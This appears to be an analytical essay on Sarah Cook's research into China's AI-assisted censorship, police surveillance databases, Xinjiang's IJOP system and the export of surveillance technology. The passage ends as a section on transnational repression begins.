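# Sarah Cook on AI-enabled surveillance and repression in China

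## Sarah Cook's work and her account of automated censorship

Sarah Cook researches censorship, surveillance and religious repression in China, and the Chinese government's efforts to shape opinion abroad. She spent much of her career at Freedom House, a US-based organisation that rates political freedom worldwide. She directed its China Media Bulletin, a monthly digest on Chinese censorship and surveillance, and was its research director for China, Hong Kong and Taiwan until early 2023. *Sarah Cook*, a later biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, lists her as a Freedom House senior adviser. She now works independently, and launched the newsletter UnderReported China, on human rights, technology and foreign influence, with *Welcome to UnderReported China* (2024). Her main Freedom House reports are *The Long Shadow of Chinese Censorship*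 (2013), *The Politburo's Predicament* (2015), *The Battle for China's Spirit* (2017) and *Beijing's Global Megaphone* (2020). She also wrote the global essays for *Beijing's Global Media Influence* (2022).

Her evidence is mostly documentary: leaked censorship orders, police procurement notices, surveillance companies' own material, court cases and news reports. For technical findings, she relies on other groups. In *China's Ever-Expanding Surveillance State* (2018), an article that Freedom House republished from The Diplomat, she described a phone-scanning app that authorities in Xinjiang had made residents install. Her details of what the app did came from an audit published by the Open Technology Fund, which supports internet freedom projects. Her newsletter takes much the same approach. *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, The Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* draws on an essay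 by two Vanderbilt University professors about documents linked to a private Chinese firm. This method works well for showing that a practice exists, but much less well for showing how common it is.

Cook writes most about people whom the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) treats as threats to its rule. They include Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the north-western region of Xinjiang; Tibetans; practitioners of Falun Gong, a meditation and spiritual practice that the CCP banned in 1999; and dissidents such as rights lawyers and independent journalists. Within the party-state (the CCP and the government bodies it directs), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and tells companies what they must remove. The police, organised locally as Public Security Bureaus, handle domestic security as well as crime, and investigate people for what they write online.

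### The "cyber superpower" strategy

Cook set out her early account of the system in *China's Cyber Superpower Strategy* (Cook, 2018), her written testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee in September 2018. The testimony began with an article that a CAC study group had published a year before in *Qiushi*, the CCP's leading journal of theory. Kania, Sacks, Triolo and colleagues (2017) translated the article in full in *China's Strategic Thinking on Building Power in Cyberspace*. The CAC officials wanted China to manage online content, secure its networks, build its own core technologies and gain a larger say in how the world governs the internet. Cook passed over most of the material on network security, much of which is ordinary government business (protecting power grids, punishing data theft), and concentrated on censorship, technology and influence abroad.

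The passage Cook stressed most concerns the party's survival. The officials wrote that a party that cannot get past the hurdle of the internet "cannot traverse the hurdle of remaining in power for the long term". Cook took this as a candid statement that the CCP censors because it believes its rule depends on it. This point has held up better than any other in her testimony. CCP leader Xi Jinping made the same link at a Politburo study session in November 2025, adding that it was "by no means alarmism". Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the CAC and is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department, quoted the remark in a *Qiushi* article on 1 December 2026. Cowhig (2026) posted the article in English in *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items*.

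This kind of doctrine helps explain why the party-state puts so much effort into censorship. Cook turned to WeChat to explain how a particular message disappears.

### How WeChat removes an image

WeChat, owned by Tencent, is the dominant messaging app in China and reportedly had a billion monthly users by early 2018. Simple keyword filters search only typed text, so Chinese users had long put sensitive words into pictures instead. *(Can't) Picture This* (2018), a paper from the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, showed what WeChat did with such pictures. Cook reported the findings to Congress the month after it was published.

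The researchers posted images from a foreign-registered account to Moments, the feed that WeChat users share with their contacts. After 60 seconds they checked whether an account tied to a mainland Chinese phone number could see them. Images that WeChat filtered automatically usually vanished within 5 to 30 seconds. The sender got no notice and could still see the image, as could contacts with foreign accounts.

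Two filters censored the images. One uses optical character recognition (OCR) to extract text from an image, then searches that text for sensitive words. The other compares the whole image with a blacklist of images and removes close matches, even if somebody has altered the copy slightly.

The OCR filter had a weak point at its first step, where the software discards colour and keeps only brightness. The researchers found that WeChat's calculation matched a standard formula:

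brightness = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

People can easily read green letters on a grey background of equal brightness, but once the colour is removed, the letters and background are the same shade and the software can't detect the text. In a larger test, the researchers made 150 such images in six colours, and all of them got past the filter.

Cook described both filters correctly but made them sound somewhat stronger than they were. She said they could close the loophole that pictures had opened, but the 150 images show that it was still open. She also called WeChat's censorship "artificial-intelligence driven", but Citizen Lab found that the image-matching filter did not use machine learning to classify what a picture showed. It caught near copies of pictures already on the list, so a new cartoon about a scandal would pass, at least until it was added.

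Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This 2* (2019) found heavier image filtering in WeChat's Moments and group chats than in one-to-one chats, which suggests that Tencent worries most about messages with a larger audience. According to a University of Toronto summary, *Citizen Lab research outlines how WeChat uses high-tech algorithms to censor images*, WeChat uses digital signatures to block images already on its blacklist in real time. It lets other images through, analyses them afterwards, and flags those that resemble material it has censored before. Users therefore extend the blacklist by sending each other pictures, and the company can only build it by inspecting what they send.

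### Accounts, companies and human reviewers

Cook told Congress that censors had closed social media accounts on a large scale over the previous year, whereas earlier they had deleted posts or targeted especially influential users. Losing a WeChat account is a heavy penalty because people use the app for everything from banking to ordering food. In Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* (2019), Cook and her colleague Mai Truong described a user who reported losing an account over a comment about Winnie the Pooh, a common way of mocking Xi. A foreign journalist, locked out for "spreading rumors" about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, had to admit the offence and submit a face scan to regain access.

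Cook and Truong wrote of tens of thousands of affected users and content providers in a year. The official totals are now far larger. In the article that Cowhig posted, Zhuang reported that special campaigns between 2021 and 2025 had removed 828 million items (roughly 450,000 a day) and led to action against 170 million accounts. These numbers support Cook's claim about scale, but they come from the regulator itself, and "illegal and undesirable information" covers much besides politics, so they cannot be used as a count of censored dissent.

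Companies remove most of the banned content, because Chinese law holds them responsible for what their users post. A firm that fails to remove it can be fined or lose its licence. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to withdraw the country's four most popular news apps for weeks. Toutiao, whose app chose stories for each reader by algorithm, was under pressure that month. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, permanently shut down the company's joke app and published an apology, translated by the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media. Zhang confessed to having "placed excessive emphasis on the role of technology" and promised to correct the flaws in machine review and raise the number of human reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

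Cook cited this expansion as something the company had done, but the company had only promised it in its apology. Even so, the move towards more human censors is clear. Lai (2018) had reported in January that Toutiao planned to hire 2,000 people to monitor content and would give priority to CCP members. Kuaishou, a live-streaming app that regulators penalised in the same month as Toutiao, set out to add 3,000 censors to a team of 2,000. The preference for party members suggests that the volume of posts was not the only reason for these hires. Toutiao already had plenty of automation, but the authorities found political judgement lacking, and the company tried to supply it by hiring people.

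The pressure continued after 2018. In Freedom House's *2021 Censorship Predictions, Facial Recognition Pushback, Hong Kong Media Arrests* (2020), Cook reported that the CAC had made the social media platform Weibo suspend its list of trending topics for a week. The CAC also halted comments on NetEase, another large internet company, for a week and fined the firm.

### From a message to a name

Police who want to punish someone for a message need somebody to keep it and attach a name, whereas a filter only has to hide it. Cook's clearest example is a leaked order dated 10 April 2018 from an internet policing department in Hangzhou, a city in eastern China. China Digital Times, a website that collects such leaks, published it, and Cook's article reported it two weeks later. The order called for an investigation of a person who had criticised Xi in a WeChat group with eight members. The person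 had used a pseudonym, but the order gave their real name, address and phone number.

Real-name registration makes a match like this possible because users have to link their accounts to their identities. A pseudonym hides a person from other users but not from the company. Once police open an investigation, Cook wrote, they have "unfettered access" to communications and personal details on WeChat and its sister service QQ. Under rules from 2016, investigators can also collect messages and Moments posts as court evidence.

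The order shows that police could identify the author, but not how they learned of the message. Software may have flagged it, or one of the other seven members may have reported it. Cook presented the case as a sign of how thoroughly the security services had penetrated these apps. That reading is fair under either explanation, but the case is not evidence that software was monitoring the chat.

Cook and Truong reported that a Guangdong professor was imprisoned for three and a half years after posting images related to Falun Gong, and that authorities arrested a 22-year-old Tibetan monk who had voiced concern about policies that reduce the use of Tibetan. In November 2020, a Chongqing court sentenced the entrepreneur Li Huaiqing to 20 years in prison in a case based largely on messages in a private WeChat group, though the charges also included fraud and extortion. Police also keep databases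 of "key individuals", people they have listed for special monitoring. Punishments like these can also deter other people. Someone who knows that police can identify who made a remark in a group of eight has good reason not to make it, which leaves less to filter.

### What machines and people each do now

Self-censorship of this sort may also make the filters worse. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, makes this argument in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. He calls it the "authoritarian data problem", a term he takes from academic work. Software learns to recognise dissent from examples, but people produce fewer of them as repression increases, and they disguise those they do produce with puns, euphemisms and words that sound like the forbidden ones. Posts on foreign platforms such as X or Facebook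 are a poor substitute, because people there do not use the coded language that people use on Weibo. Law concludes that AI tools do the first scan and human reviewers make the final decision, particularly on ambiguous cases.

Law's essay is a campaigner's synthesis and contains no original tests. It includes a user's report from September 2025, after a live microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about living to 150. The user joked about "immortality" to a colleague on WeChat. The message appeared on the user's desktop but disappeared from their phone and never reached the colleague.

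*The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, gives more detailed evidence of the same division of labour. It describes the content review products that Baidu, the search company, sells to other firms. Baidu's models score text, images, audio, video and live streams as they arrive. Depending on the score, the system blocks an item, limits its spread or queues it for a human reviewer. Reviewers handle satire, coded speech and other content that depends on context, and their decisions are used to train the models further. This account rests largely on Baidu's marketing, so it is better evidence of how the products are meant to work than of how well they work.

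Job advertisements are stronger evidence that companies still hire people to review content. In a sample of 100 from 2025, ASPI found companies recruiting content reviewers, most often at 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), and asking for "political acumen" and a sense for news. Some wanted reviewers who knew Uyghur or Tibetan. Chinese companies' commercial language models handle those languages badly because 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans are a small market, but a state-funded laboratory in Beijing is building models to monitor opinion in both languages.

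It is less certain how well coded language protects dissidents. Law is hopeful, and points to the blank sheets of paper that people held up in protest at Covid restrictions, a symbol that no censor had on a list. But feedback from reviewers to the models reduces the data problem. A new pun gets through until a reviewer understands it, and then it becomes a training example. Code words probably still delay censorship, and for a protest a few hours may be enough, but they are unlikely to provide lasting safety. Both Law and ASPI rely on evidence from 2025 or earlier, and language models have improved a lot since, so the share of cases that need a person has probably shrunk.

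Much of Cook's 2018 account therefore still holds. Companies censor under threat of punishment, software does the bulk screening, and people make the political judgements. The software has advanced beyond matching near-copies, and two practices have become far more prominent than they were in her testimony. Platforms now rank unwelcome posts lower in feeds and search results, so few people see them and the author may never notice. Tencent and Baidu also sell censorship as a service, so a small firm can meet its legal duties without building its own filters.

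Blacklists are still in use despite these changes. In September 2026, during a CAC campaign against the misuse of AI, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that the large platforms had strengthened their detection systems and expanded their databases of "known violation samples". It also reported that chatbot providers, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu, had tightened their review of training data and chatbot output.

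## How police databases and cameras single people out

Chinese police kept lists of "key individuals" to watch long before they had facial recognition. Cook's most detailed work on them is a study with Emile Dirks, then a PhD candidate in Toronto, which Freedom House published in October 2019. It opens in 2017 in Yunnan, a province bordering Myanmar, where police checking visas at a private language school found a foreign student who had left his passport at his hotel. An officer typed the student's name into a handheld device, which showed his passport number and the hotel's address. Dirks and Cook argued that such policing went on all over China, though most reports of it had come from Xinjiang.

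### What the study examined

Dirks and Cook drew on more than 70 local government notices from 2011 to 2019 that showed whom officials treated as key individuals. The notices came from 26 of China's 34 official provinces and regions, which include Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, so they cover most of the mainland. Dirks and Cook also found at least 13 tenders in which police in seven provinces or large cities sought databases of key individuals between October 2015 and May 2019. They looked at 40 companies that build such systems, but could not examine the products directly and relied on help manuals, screenshots and promotional material. Their evidence of police buying the software covers far fewer places than their evidence for the lists, which is close to nationwide.

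The Ministry of Public Security's 2007 guidelines define key individuals as people "suspected of threatening national security or public order", and list serious offenders, released prisoners and drug users. The local notices were much broader, often mentioning people with mental illnesses, Falun Gong practitioners and petitioners, who take grievances to higher authorities. They also covered people involved in "stability maintenance" cases, a label officials often apply to activists and protesters.

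Police priorities differed by place and year. Police paid more attention to Christians in Zhejiang, to Falun Gong in the far north-east and to Tibetan Buddhists in Tibet, Sichuan and Qinghai. Military veterans with grievances became a concern across the country from 2017. Dirks and Cook also wrote that police focused on petitioners and the mentally ill before the 19th Party Congress, which they misdated to 2018 instead of October 2017.

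### From a train ticket to a police file

The model for many of these databases was the Dynamic Control System, which dates from 2006 and held records on more than two million registered drug users. It depended on the machine-readable identity cards that China had brought in a few years earlier.

Suppose a registered drug user buys a train ticket, which requires an ID number. The system matches the number to the person and alerts the police, who can then work out where the person is. Officers intercept the person, test their urine for drugs and add the result to their electronic file. The next ticket purchase can set off the same process. Police also collect fingerprints and DNA for the file.

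The system only has to match two numbers, which requires no camera or machine learning. Someone who gave up drugs years ago could set off the same alert, because the system checks for the registration, not for anything the person has done since.

Companies soon adapted the design to other groups. By 2008, police were using a product from Hongda Software to record who had introduced a Falun Gong practitioner to the movement, where and with whom they practised, and how committed they were. A later product, Yidiantong's Key Person Control, stores bank and social media details for everyone listed and adds fields for each group: psychological evaluations for the mentally ill, the content of petitioners' complaints, and the Chinese contact responsible for a foreign visitor. Some products also cover internal migrants and clergy from state-approved religions. Yidiantong claimed its database exchanged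 data in real time with hotels, internet cafés, airports and railway stations. Several companies advertised links to facial-recognition cameras.

### Lookup, alert, face matching and prediction

Descriptions of these systems often conflate four functions, and Dirks and Cook provide much better evidence for some than for others.

- **Record lookup:** an officer enters a name or number and reads the file. The Yunnan incident shows police doing this.
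- **Automatic alert:** the system notifies police when a listed person's ID number turns up somewhere. Dirks and Cook describe this as working practice for drug users. For other groups they rely mainly on product descriptions.
- **Face matching:** software compares a face on camera with stored photographs. Here they have only companies' claims.
- **Prediction:** software estimates who will cause trouble in future, including people on no list. Their study offers no evidence of this.

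In 2020, the online magazine ChinaFile published an analysis of about 76,000 procurement notices. Police in Luchuan county, in the southern region of Guangxi, wanted cameras that could check faces against up to five blacklists, with a different alarm for each. A party office in Hangzhou bought a system that could hold 999 blacklists, each with its own threshold for how closely a face must resemble a stored photograph to set off the alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people on the list but also flags more people who aren't on it.

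ChinaFile also found a 2017 notice in which police in a district of the north-eastern city of Harbin sought software that would learn from old terrorism cases and then "classify and make predictions about all people". The notice shows that the police wanted such a tool, but not that any company delivered one that worked.

### Xinjiang

In an April 2018 article, a year before her study with Dirks, Cook presented Xinjiang as an "incubator" of surveillance and described cameras, checkpoints and informants watching most residents, especially Uyghurs and Kazakhs. From July 2017, residents had to install Jingwang ("Clean Net"), an app that scanned their phones for files that the authorities considered dangerous or too religious. The technical audit that Cook cited found that the app sent data to government servers over channels so insecure that almost anyone could intercept or alter the data.

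The main police data system in Xinjiang is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). The campaign group Human Rights Watch described it in *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region* (2018), using procurement notices, official reports and interviews. The platform collects data from cameras, checkpoints and "wifi sniffers", devices that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones. It also draws on health, banking and family planning records, and on officials' notes from home visits. It sends officials lists of names that they are supposed to act on the same day. Two people said they had seen it generate lists of people for police to round up. Some of the people it flagged were later held without trial in "political education" centres.

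Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) showed what could put someone on a list. The group obtained the mobile app that officials use with the platform, and the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse-engineered it. The app treated 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. The system flagged people who used more electricity than normal, left their registered area without permission or used a phone registered to someone else. Much of it appeared to run on simple conditional rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner. Human Rights Watch could not tell how much the central system also used more advanced analysis.

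On this evidence, the IJOP is mostly an automatic alert system, though the authorities promoted it as a way to predict terrorism. Unlike the drug-user database, it covers everyone in the region, and its alerts can have different consequences. Neither difference requires sophisticated software. ASPI notes that early versions misidentified some people or wrongly rated them "high risk", while police had orders to follow the platform without question. Police under such orders can send large numbers of people to detention even if the platform's rules are crude.

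The study with Dirks complicates the idea that Xinjiang was the incubator, because the drug-user database came ten years before the first IJOP procurement notices of August 2016. Other parts of the Xinjiang system also came from elsewhere. Human Rights Watch traced its street-corner police stations to Tibet, where Xinjiang's party secretary, Chen Quanguo, had previously served, and its division of neighbourhoods into small "grids" to a 2004 trial in Beijing. ASPI still holds that the most intrusive methods started in Xinjiang and spread to Han-majority areas.

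According to ChinaFile's comparison, police across China used largely the same technology but chose their targets differently. Police in Xinjiang watched all members of particular ethnic groups, while those elsewhere concentrated on listed individuals and outsiders. This seems the better account, though ethnic targeting has also spread beyond Xinjiang. Notices from Guangxi and Beijing included requests for cameras that could detect whether a person was Uyghur. In a statement to the Uyghur Tribunal, Healy (2021) described how such software classifies people's ethnicity by their facial features. It can do this without identifying them, so it can single out Uyghurs who are not on any police list.

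### Tibet

The evidence from Tibetan areas is thinner. Turquoise Roof's *Weaponising Big Data* (2024), a joint project with the London group Tibet Watch, relies heavily on the account of one refugee from Golog, a Tibetan area of Qinghai province. Police at a checkpoint made the refugee install the National Anti-Fraud Centre app on the way home from school. Anyone who deleted it had to install it again at the next checkpoint.

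The Ministry of Public Security released this app throughout China in 2021 to combat online scams. Users register with a face scan while holding up their identity card, and the app can scan for other apps on the phone. The researchers ran it and found that it had access to sensitive data and important phone functions. They concluded that police could use the data for wider surveillance, but did not show that they do.

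They also found procurement notices for a platform that merges police databases in the Tibet Autonomous Region. Golog lies outside that region, so any link between the app and the platform is an inference. In *China's biometric surveillance in Tibet matures to integration projects*, Biometric Update pointed out that both groups advocate for Tibetan independence and thought it unlikely that police monitor such a remote, thinly populated area as completely as they do Xinjiang.

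According to the *Digital Rights Report* (2026), a monthly digest from the group Human Rights in China, police arrested 97 Tibetans in 2025 under the Cybersecurity Law for livestreaming and posting videos in Tibetan. Many others stopped going online out of fear.

### Falun Gong practitioners, petitioners and activists

The best available count of Falun Gong arrests involving cameras comes from the movement itself. The Falun Dafa Information Center's *The Latest Victims of China's Surveillance State* draws on Minghui, a Falun Gong website that publishes first-hand accounts from China. The centre identified 54 practitioners whom police had detained between November 2022 and November 2023 after cameras recorded them in activities such as hanging posters or leaving leaflets at people's doors. They were between 49 and 87 years old, and 45 were women. At the time of writing, 39 remained in detention,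 16 of whom had received prison sentences of between ten months and five and a half years. Ma Changqing, a 70-year-old who was sentenced to four years for hanging a poster, died in custody in September 2023.

Minghui has an obvious interest in publicising persecution, and outsiders can check few of its reports. Weiquanwang, a network of lawyers and rights defenders, also reported at least seven of the prosecutions. The centre selected cases that involved cameras, so the 54 cases are no basis for estimating what share of Falun Gong detentions begin with a camera. The true number of such cases may well be higher, since some arrests will never be reported on a website abroad.

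The cases are also weak evidence that police use face matching. A practitioner who left Beijing in 2022 said that police go through recordings to confirm who distributed flyers. In Fujian, a man found banned books outside apartment doors, checked the recording from a neighbour's camera and reported a teacher, who later received three years in prison.

The Falun Dafa Information Center's *Surveillance Giant Hikvision Assists Police in Tracking Falun Gong* reports that the research firm IPVM found police software alarms labelled "Falun Gong", "religion" and "unlawful assemblies" in a technical document from the camera maker Hikvision. Cameras can't detect beliefs, so a Falun Gong alarm presumably depends on a list of known practitioners like the one in Hongda's database.

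Among activists, the clearest cases come from the "White Paper" protests against Covid restrictions in 2022. ASPI notes that police traced and visited even people who had covered their faces. Phone tracking is a more likely explanation for those visits than facial recognition, but it is usually hard to tell which tool led police to someone. The rights advocate Xu Zhiyong hid for almost two months without using a mobile phone before police caught him in February 2020. ChinaFile could not establish whether cameras had helped. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told the magazine that definitive evidence in such cases was extremely hard to find.

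### How many people, and how well does it work?

Dirks and Cook wrote that these technologies affect "tens of millions of people all over China". They gave no calculation, and the only firm count in their article is of about two million drug users. The larger figure is plausible if it means everyone in the categories that police may monitor, since internal migrants alone would well exceed it. But police do not necessarily have a file on everyone in these categories, or follow the movements of everyone who has a file. "Tens of millions" is best read as a rough estimate of the people exposed to such monitoring.

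The vendors' claims need similar caution. A company bidding for police contracts has an incentive to say that its database works with every camera and hotel in the city, and Dirks and Cook marked these statements as claims. They were less careful when they wrote that police, who once visited dissidents at sensitive times, "may" now monitor them continuously. The products they described would allow this, but the two had little evidence of how often it happened.

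Human Rights Watch argued in December 2018 that China's surveillance was "more fearsome in theory than in practice". A researcher working for the police complained that people speculated about big data far more than they used it. Records were incomplete, and systems from different companies did not work together. Even in Xinjiang, the authorities had to mobilise 1.1 million officials to stay with Muslim families and monitor them. One woman under house arrest said that her minders photographed her doing different things around the house, went home, and later sent in the pictures as if they had taken them on different days.

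ChinaFile's notices also showed that surveillance was fragmented. More than 8,500 separate state and party bodies had bought equipment, often without much coordination, and a system that tracked someone in one county might lose them in the next. When Chongxin county in Gansu sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019, it listed only five as suitable for facial recognition. ChinaFile called the overall system an "unfinished patchwork". Samantha Hoffman, then an analyst at ASPI, warned against making too much of this because, she said, the projects run over many years and can be effective well before they are complete.

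Some matches lead to arrests. Cook's 2018 article mentioned police using facial recognition to catch a suspect among 60,000 people at a concert, and a police newspaper reported in 2020 that officers in Hangzhou had arrested a fugitive within 17 minutes. But the authorities publicise their successes and say little about people they miss or wrongly stop. Freedom House's *Countering CCP Transnational Repression, Virus App Misuse, Hong Kong Press Barred* (2022) cited bidding documents, examined by the New York Times, showing that police held more than 2.5 billion facial images at any given time.

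### Police, courts and prisons in 2025

ASPI found that many police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. One bureau in Gansu said its system could analyse suspects' movements and their vehicles' features. ASPI cautioned that officials and vendors both gain by exaggerating, and judged that city surveillance platforms were at a fairly early stage of using generative AI. Language models have improved greatly since then. They now do well at reconciling messy records from different agencies, a task that held police back in 2018, so the gap between what police want these systems to do and what they can do has probably narrowed.

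The evidence from the courts is firmer, because two academics had inside access to Shanghai's "206 System" and used data from 2018 to 2021. The company iFlyTek built the system to combine police, prosecution and court records. It used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history, to inform decisions on arrest, detention and bail. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation without fully disclosing the data, the model or its accuracy. Prosecutors who depart from the advice of a newer Shanghai system are asked to explain why and file an approval form. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so a defendant has little chance of exposing a mistake.

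Prisons are trying similar tools. A facial-recognition roll call at Panyu Prison in Guangzhou flags inmates who look angry so a psychologist can intervene. Prison authorities in Fujian said they were using DeepSeek to combine prisoners' communications, family background and risk reports, and to build models that predict trends. These descriptions come from the authorities and do not establish that the software can read anger or forecast behaviour.

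### The Zhangjiakou leak

A leak in 2026 exposed police software containing real people's records, which outsiders rarely see. A researcher who uses the name NetAskari found an unsecured dashboard built for the police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing, to track foreigners. HRIC reported that the dashboard labelled Sophia Yan, a former China correspondent for the Telegraph, as "trackable". It held her passport and phone numbers, 78 sightings of her at one intersection and a chart of her associates.

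Chinascope's *China's Shadow Net*, a summary of reporting by Deutsche Welle, adds that the system logged the carriage and seat of targets arriving by high-speed train, face scans from ski-resort turnstiles, and visits to areas where petitioners often gather. The system could alert police when certain journalists entered the area.

The dashboard shows that somebody had already joined travel records, camera sightings and personal contacts into profiles of named people, which is much stronger evidence of integration than the sales material available in 2019. It was a demonstration version without full connections to live data, so it does not prove that Zhangjiakou police were following anyone in real time. The exposed records included NetAskari's own passport photo, phone number and train seats, which bears out a warning from Dirks and Cook about the security of such databases.

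## How surveillance tools and censored AI models spread abroad

Chinese surveillance and censorship reach people in other countries in three ways. Companies sell equipment to foreign governments, which is the subject of Cook's oldest argument. Hackers and contractors linked to the party-state collect information on people abroad and sometimes try to silence them. And AI models that companies built to satisfy Chinese censors are used in phones and apps around the world.

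### The feedback loop

In the April 2018 article that Freedom House republished, Cook argued that China's police were helping the country's surveillance companies sell abroad. The police pay the companies for facial recognition and other tools, and the work gives the companies data to train their algorithms. This makes their products, in her words, "more effective and attractive to foreign autocrats".

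Her examples came from Yitu, a Chinese facial recognition company that had supplied wearable cameras with facial recognition to a law enforcement agency in Malaysia. It had also opened an office in Singapore, where it was preparing to bid for a government project to use its software in public spaces.

Five months later, Cook told Congress that foreign contracts could supply useful data too. Facial recognition makes more mistakes on groups that are rare in its training images. Zimbabwe's government had just made a deal that would give CloudWalk, a Chinese company, images of sub-Saharan Africans. Cook argued that developers could combine these with images of ethnic Chinese and Uyghurs to correct race-related errors and win customers elsewhere. She offered this as a possibility, with no evidence that it had happened.

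### Do police contracts produce better exporters?

Economists have since tested most of this loop. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, matched 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms with government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and with official records of new software. They could not see how much data each contract provided, so they used the number of newer surveillance cameras per person in the area as a stand-in. They then compared firms whose first police contract came from an area with many cameras ("data-rich") with firms whose first came from an area with few ("data-poor"):

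effect of extra data = growth in products after a data-rich contract − growth after a data-poor contract

This comparison removes the effect of benefits that any police contract brings, such as money and connections. After three years, firms with data-rich contracts had gained about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, equal to 20.2% of their output before the contract, and 2.9 more products for government use. The two groups followed similar trends before their contracts, which makes it more likely that the data caused the difference.

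The effect is modest, because firms with data-poor contracts also added an estimated 5.8 commercial products over the same three years. Most of the growth therefore came with any police contract, whether or not the area had many cameras. The economists counted products but did not measure how accurately they recognised faces.

A second study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), looked at contracts that police signed after local unrest. Firms that won one produced 48.6% more software within two years and became three times as likely to start exporting. The technology also seems to have helped the police, which gives them a reason to keep buying it. Weather that normally encourages protest led to less unrest in places where police had already bought more of the technology. The economists inferred the political motive from the timing of the contracts, and they did not claim that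 repression was the main source of China's AI innovation.

### Who buys

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,636 international surveillance AI deals between 2008 and 2021, including 250 by Chinese companies and 215 by US companies. China exported to 83 of the world's 100 largest economies and the United States to 57. The US Agency for Global Media (USAGM) gives a larger number, 102 countries, based on research supported by the Open Technology Fund. That figure covers censorship and surveillance "technologies and tactics", a much broader category than AI deals.

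China's deals were split almost evenly between mature democracies and other countries, so Cook's "foreign autocrats" accounts for only about half of them. But after adjusting for China's trade in other advanced technologies, Beraja and colleagues found that it was 22 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. They found no such pattern in US exports.

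Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. A large rise in unrest (one standard deviation) was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of importing it that year, though the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error about half its size. Countries that imported more during unrest also tended to see the quality of their elections decline. The economists suggested that governments tightening their control may both import the technology and weaken elections, and did not blame the technology for the decline.

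These studies support Cook's argument that police contracts help Chinese companies develop products and start exporting. None shows that foreign governments choose Chinese products because police data has improved them. Subsidies, price or product features could also explain the sales. US companies' own export bans are a less likely explanation, because only three of the 23 US firms in the data had announced one, and China's exports already tilted towards autocracies before the first ban in 2018.

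Cook also told Congress in 2018 that Chinese firms were expected to control 44% of the global facial recognition market by 2023. She took this forecast from a news report about facial recognition devices, and it does not show what share the firms reached. The trade data does not show this either, because China's 250 deals, about 15% of the total, exclude sales inside China, which would count towards a share of the global market.

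### Other suppliers and the buyers' own reasons

Governments might buy surveillance systems even if China sold none. *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption*, a brief by Peterson and Hoffman (2022) for the US think tank Brookings, lists suppliers in the United States, Israel, Russia, Europe, Japan and South Korea. Security agents in Muammar Gaddafi's Libya spied on journalists with technology from the French company Amesys. Chinese surveillance companies rely heavily on US chips. Leaders in Latin America and Southeast Asia say they want these systems to improve public safety and reduce the burden on police, although officials often leave "public security" undefined.

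Local laws also affect how the equipment is used. In 2017 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 facial recognition cameras. French law bans real-time facial recognition, so the city does not use all their features. Myanmar's capital, Naypyidaw, has 335 Huawei cameras in a system that alerts the authorities to people on a wanted list. After the 2021 coup, the junta removed legal protections against surveillance without a warrant.

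Peterson and Hoffman still judged Chinese exports the greater risk, because companies often design them for coercion. They also worried about data flowing back to the supplier, much as Cook had with Zimbabwe. Their objection weakens any claim that China alone is driving the worldwide spread of surveillance, but it does less to weaken Cook's narrower point that China's home market gives its companies an advantage.

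### A censorship system for sale

A leak in 2025 provided unusually direct evidence of exports. The research group InterSecLab analysed more than 100,000 leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a private Chinese company with ties to Mesalab, a laboratory at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Geedge sells systems resembling the "Great Firewall", which China uses to block foreign websites. InterSecLab identified government clients in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and in a fifth country it could not name.

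The systems use deep packet inspection, in which network equipment examines the data being sent as well as its destination. This lets operators block particular services, monitor mobile subscribers in real time and set different rules for each region. In Myanmar, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall*, operators reportedly monitor as many as 81 million simultaneous connections. One phone can hold many connections at once, so this is not a count of people. In Pakistan, where the government was already monitoring its networks before Geedge arrived, the company's equipment works alongside what remains of the older systems.

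Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) adds that Geedge's staff manage the foreign systems from China, and that the company shares data on its clients' internet users with students at Mesalab. Geedge also runs test projects in Xinjiang, Fujian and Jiangsu. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* points out that software updates can give foreign clients features that Geedge first tested in China.

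This is the closest match to Cook's loop so far, because the same company tests at home, sells abroad and sends foreign data back to China. But Geedge sells network filtering, so the leak does not confirm what she said about facial recognition. The supply chain is also not purely Chinese. An investigation by several news organisations, carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), found links between Geedge and European firms. One of them, the French technology group Thales, said it had nothing to do with the product's surveillance function.

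### Reaching people outside China

Equipment sales give foreign governments more power over their own residents, while in transnational repression a government monitors, threatens or silences people who live outside its borders. In her September 2025 newsletter, Cook described two malware campaigns against exiled Tibetans before the Dalai Lama's 90th birthday that July. The security firm Zscaler and TibCERT, a Tibetan cybersecurity group, had investigated them.

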